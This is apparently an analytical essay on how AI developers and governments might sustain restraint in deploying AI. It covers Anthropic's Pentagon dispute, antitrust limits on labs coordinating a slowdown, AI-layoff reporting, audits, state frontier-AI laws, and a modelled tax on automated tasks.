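The contract itself was a small loss. It was worth $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year, which is about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported that month. The government's retaliation was potentially far more expensive, because the designation could scare off other customers. Anthropic told a court that the government's actions might cost it between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars in 2026.

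Anthropic's rivals did not hold out with it. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI said its agreement protected the same two limits, but critics doubted this because it also allowed all lawful uses. Altman soon conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added clearer wording against surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's stand did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI, but it probably made OpenAI's contract somewhat stricter.

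Anthropic also gained from refusing. Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps the next day, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the same limits. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $30 billion in April. Most of that growth probably came from demand for its coding tools, which was already rising fast, so nobody can say how much the refusal added. The growth shows that the punishment did not cripple the company, though a developer with fewer private customers might not have survived it.

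The courts have not settled whether the government may impose this penalty. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

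In the two-firm town, a fine on any firm that automated made holding back the best choice, but here the company that held back was penalized and its rivals kept the customer. If the appeals ruling stands, other developers that sell to the government will have to weigh that penalty when deciding whether to keep a limit on their models.

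## What outside help does restraint need, and may competitors agree to it?

A company needs no one's permission to keep its support staff or hold back an AI model on its own, but it may break the law if it agrees with its rivals to do the same. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements between separate companies that unreasonably restrain trade. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst of these agreements as crimes, and customers who overpaid can sue for three times their loss.

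Customers might sue over a pact to limit automation because it would keep prices higher. In the layoff model's seven-firm example, each firm starts with sales of $150 million. Sales fall to about $127 million if every firm automates 65% of its work, and to about $138 million if a pact holds them all to 35%. The firms produce the same amount either way, so prices are about 8% higher with the pact. Many customers are also workers and would have more to spend because of the pact, but an antitrust court would look at competition among the seven firms and ignore the wider economy.

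Courts treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing how an agreement helps and harms competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

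### What may a company say in public?

A company may announce its own plans, and rivals may copy them. Matching behaviour does not prove an agreement, and since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest one. One such fact is conduct that would lose a company money unless its rivals did the same. An employer that keeps its staff because they are worth more than the software can easily defend itself, but one that practises restraint in the strict sense, by giving up profit, has to explain why it did so without an understanding with its rivals.

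A conditional promise is riskier. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, told analysts the terms on which his company would end a price war with its main rival. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, treated this as an invitation to collude. Valassis settled in 2006, although the FTC had not shown that the rival accepted. A company that says "We will slow down if our competitors do" is making much the same kind of offer. OpenAI's framework lets the company loosen safeguards if a rival does, which is probably safer because OpenAI is threatening to compete more, not offering to compete less.

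Antitrust law also makes pacts harder to run. Exchanging audited figures and making members who exceeded a limit pay their rivals helped price-fixing cartels survive, but these practices also gave prosecutors evidence.

### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They claim to represent all paying subscribers in the country and argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

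The plaintiffs' evidence comes mostly from public statements. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the complaint traces the alleged coordination back to July. That month senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and called on the government to support a global effort.

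The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that the companies may ask for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even for rules that would reduce competition.

The suit looks weak on the public evidence. Four executives agreed that a slower pace would be wise, but none named a limit or a date. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something. Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release its latest model after its own tests found safety risks, a decision a company may make alone. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, which is normal for a class action less than three months old. Even a weak suit could discourage cooperation if lawyers tell executives to stop answering one another in public.

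### Do the companies need an exemption?

Amodei had expected this problem, and his essay suggested that the government could mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The two positions are compatible if they concern different kinds of cooperation. Labs can probably share test methods under existing law, but an agreement on how fast to release models is much harder to defend.

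Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. In August, Schnabel and Crane backed a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate joint work on security risks (*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, 2026).

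The Trump administration has been hostile to AI companies' request that Congress and regulators grant them a broad antitrust exemption, which would cover a coordinated slowdown. It called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect incumbents from new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Some critics of big technology companies agree with the administration. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" and propose a way to hold safety talks without an exemption.

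It is reasonable to suspect the leading labs' motives. A pact to slow down would spare them some of the cost of racing, and a broad antitrust exemption would protect them whether their motive was safety or profit. But companies that sincerely wanted to slow down would ask for the same thing, so the request is weak evidence of their motives.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether competing labs would need special protection to slow the rollout of new capabilities together. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they have described. One recommended a standard-setting organisation, and another preferred regulation because the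 developers had shown they lacked the incentive to be safe on their own. A third warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. At least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber did not name the experts or say how many took each view.

Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, likewise thinks labs have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. But a review letter would not have stopped the subscribers' suit, because it states only what the Justice Department intends to do. Congress can block private suits by passing an antitrust exemption, as it did for the industry codes of 1933.

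Companies also lack general guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the government's 2000 guidelines on the subject at the end of its term. The Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

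### Would an agreement on jobs fare better?

An agreement to protect jobs would probably fare worse in court than an agreement on safety. Labs that adopt a common safety test can argue that it gives customers a better product, and courts usually judge common standards under the rule of reason. An agreement among employers to automate less would mostly benefit workers and the employers themselves, while customers would pay more. One of the Chamber's experts argued that *Professional Engineers* may bar agencies from offsetting competitive harm with noncompetitive benefits, and saving jobs is a noncompetitive benefit.

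European law is somewhat more open. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors have a chapter on sustainability, defined to include labour rights. But companies would still have to show that the customers who paid more got a fair share of the benefits.

US employers can also lawfully agree to limit automation through collective bargaining, a route that AI developers lack. Courts exempt the terms of genuine collective bargaining from antitrust law, even when many employers negotiate together. This is why the dockworkers' union and the port employers could agree to ban fully automated terminals along a whole coast. Seven firms could therefore limit automation in a joint contract with a union, but they could not use the contract to drive out an eighth firm. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a union loses its antitrust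 exemption if it conspires with some employers to impose terms on others. Employers can use this route only where their workers have a union.

### Making job cuts visible

Governments can support restraint without an agreement between competitors. The lightest form of help is to require employers to report when they replace workers with AI, so that rivals learn sooner when others abandon restraint. This also avoids an antitrust problem, because rivals can get from official statistics information that they might not be allowed to exchange directly.

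Current US rules provide little information about whether AI causes layoffs. The federal WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of plant closures and mass layoffs, but not to say whether AI caused them. In March 2025, New York added a checkbox to its own notice form for employers to indicate whether automation contributed to the layoffs. Almost a year later, according to Bloomberg, no employer had ticked it. Either AI had caused none of those layoffs or employers saw no reason to report it.

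Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner went further in the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill they introduced in November 2025. It would make large companies and federal agencies report quarterly to the Labor Department on how many people they had laid off, hired, retrained or decided not to replace because of AI. At the hypothetical company from the section on job pledges, AI took over the work of 900 people. The bill would require that company to report the 300 posts it left empty, but probably not the 600 contractors whose agreements ran out.

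The bill also leaves each employer to judge what AI caused. Reports of total paid hours, including contractors' hours, would be harder to manipulate because no manager would have to name a cause. Either kind of report would only provide information, and readers might not punish the company. Investors who rewarded Block for replacing staff might use the figures to choose which company's shares to buy next.

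### What can auditors add?

Companies can report falsely, so the next form of help is an outside check. The seven-firm pact shows how good the check has to be. Suppose an auditor visits every year and catches a cheat with probability q each time, and the others end the pact once they know. A firm that cheats doubles its gain until it is caught, so keeping the pact pays if

q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

where δ is the weight that firms give to next year's profit. If δ is 0.9, the auditor needs to catch only 11% of cheats each year. If δ is 0.54, because the firms expect the pact to end soon anyway, the auditor has to catch 85%. Weak audits can therefore support a pact among patient firms, but not among firms that expect new technology to overtake it.

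The figure also depends on auditors wanting to find breaches. The six companies in September's White House accord promised outside audits. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) reports that Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute criticized them for writing the principles themselves and hiring the auditor. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fee.

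### Heading off a law

The threat of a law can give companies a reason to hold back even if legislators never pass it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this for pollution. Companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily, and citizens then decide whether to organise and lobby for a rule. Companies can prevent a campaign by cleaning up just enough that citizens would gain too little from a rule to justify the expense and effort of lobbying.

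Suppose a law limiting AI layoffs would be worth $50 million a year to workers and cost each of seven firms $8 million a year. Unions would have to spend the equivalent of $20 million a year to win it. They will not campaign if voluntary restraint already gives workers $30 million a year, since the law would then add only $20 million. Six firms can prevent the law if each spends $5 million a year on restraint that gives workers the same amount. None of the six would quit, because quitting would save it $5 million but bring in a law that costs it $8 million. The seventh firm avoids the law without contributing.

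Workers end up with $30 million, the same as they would have had after paying for a successful campaign, and all seven firms are better off. Maxwell and colleagues likewise find conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off once they count the cost of lobbying. If organising became cheaper, firms would have to offer more. With a campaign cost of $10 million, they would need to offer $40 million of restraint to prevent the law.

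Maxwell and colleagues tested this with US data on toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how easily citizens could organise. Companies cut their toxic releases more where the threat of a law was greater. But places with many conservationists may also have had customers and employees who pressed companies directly, so the data can't fully separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of the threat.

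The threat of regulation has to remain believable. Federal pressure on AI companies is currently weak. Trump rejected calls for regulation in September and told the United Nations that his administration would oppose global efforts to control AI. State legislatures are now the more serious threat, although in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

### Promises that become duties

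Three states have turned parts of the AI developers' voluntary promises into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

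These laws reduce free riding, because a developer that never signed a pledge has the same duties as one that did. They would have applied to xAI when it released Grok 4 without a safety report. They also have some effect outside California and New York, because no large developer can easily give up customers in those states.

Developers still write their own frameworks. They could once make ambitious promises at no legal risk, but now they have a reason to promise less or to add exceptions for what their rivals do. The laws might therefore make frameworks more reliable but less ambitious. California also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer that finds a more efficient training method could build a dangerous model below that threshold.

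The penalties are small. A first violation in New York costs up to $1 million, which is about 17 hours of sales for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue and about 17 minutes for Anthropic at the $30 billion annual rate it had reached by April. In the two-firm town, a fine worked only if it exceeded the gain from abandoning restraint, and releasing a model a week early could easily be worth more than $1 million. The laws probably deter more through publicity and by giving employees a protected way to report problems.

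None of the three laws limits how many jobs a company may replace with AI.

### A tax on each automated task

A Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they cause others, could directly change the decision to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that it is the only policy they examined that closes the over-automation gap completely.

A tax of τ on each automated task reduces what a firm saves from s to s − τ. With ℓ as the sales lost per task, N the number of firms and k the difficulty of integrating AI, each firm stops at

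a = (s − τ − ℓ/N)/k

The share that is jointly best for the firms is (s − ℓ)/k. The two are equal when τ + ℓ/N = ℓ, so the tax has to be

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

The tax equals the part of the lost sales that falls on the other firms. In the seven-firm example, with a wage of 1 per task, the sales lost per automated task (ℓ) are 0.35, so the tax is 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30. The tax raises the cost of AI from 30 to 60 cents per dollar of wages, and each firm automates 35% of its work instead of 65%.

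Each firm would pay $10.5 million a year in tax. If the government returned the money in equal shares, regardless of how much each firm had automated, every firm would earn $4.5 million more than without the tax, the same gain as under a full pact that nobody broke. If the government kept the money, each firm would earn $6 million less than without the tax. Owners therefore have reason to support the tax only if they get most of the money back. Giving it to displaced workers instead would replace more of their lost pay, so the firms would need a smaller tax.

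The right rate is sensitive to the model's assumptions. Each row changes one thing in the example.

| Change to the example | Tax per dollar of wages replaced |
| --- | --- |
| None | 30 cents |
| Government pays the tax revenue to displaced workers | 21 cents |
| Displaced workers recover 75% of their pay, not 30% | 11 cents |
| Workers spend 5% of their income in the sector, not 50% | 3 cents |
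| AI produces 20% more per task than a person | 52 cents |

A tax that is somewhat too low still helps. At 15 cents, firms automate 50% of their work, which recovers three quarters of the profit they lose to over-automation. But a tax that is far too high can leave firms worse off than no tax. If workers actually recover 75% of their pay and the government charges 30 cents instead of 11, each firm earns $1.9 million less than the jointly best profit, compared with $0.6 million less under no tax.

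### Three objections to the tax

To collect the tax, officials have to know which tasks AI has taken over. They can demand payroll and purchasing records, but those show what a firm spends on AI, not whether the AI replaces its staff or helps them. A new company that has never employed anyone has no replaced workers to count.

A subsidy to employers of 30 cents per dollar of wages would avoid much of this. A firm would lose the subsidy on any task it automated, so it would stop automating at 35%, as it does under the tax, and officials would need only payroll records. But the subsidy would cost $19.5 million a year per firm, and someone would have to fund it. Taxing labour less relative to machines would be a cheaper step in the same direction. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that the tax system encourages too much automation, and estimate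 that better-balanced taxes would raise employment by about 4%.

The tax may also prevent some of the gains from AI. If AI produces 20% more per task than a person, limiting the seven firms to 35% automation instead of the 83% they would choose reduces their output by about 8%. Customers then have less to buy, a loss the model leaves out. Where AI's main benefit is better medical care or cheaper housing, a government might reasonably accept some over-automation to get it.

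Foreign competition is the hardest problem for a single country. With the tax, each of the seven firms spends about $92 million a year on wages, AI, integration and tax. A foreign firm that automates 65% and pays no tax does the same work for about $76 million. A matching charge on imports can work for carbon, because a steelmaker's emissions are fairly easy to estimate, but customs officials have no practical way to know how many of a foreign call centre's answers came from AI.
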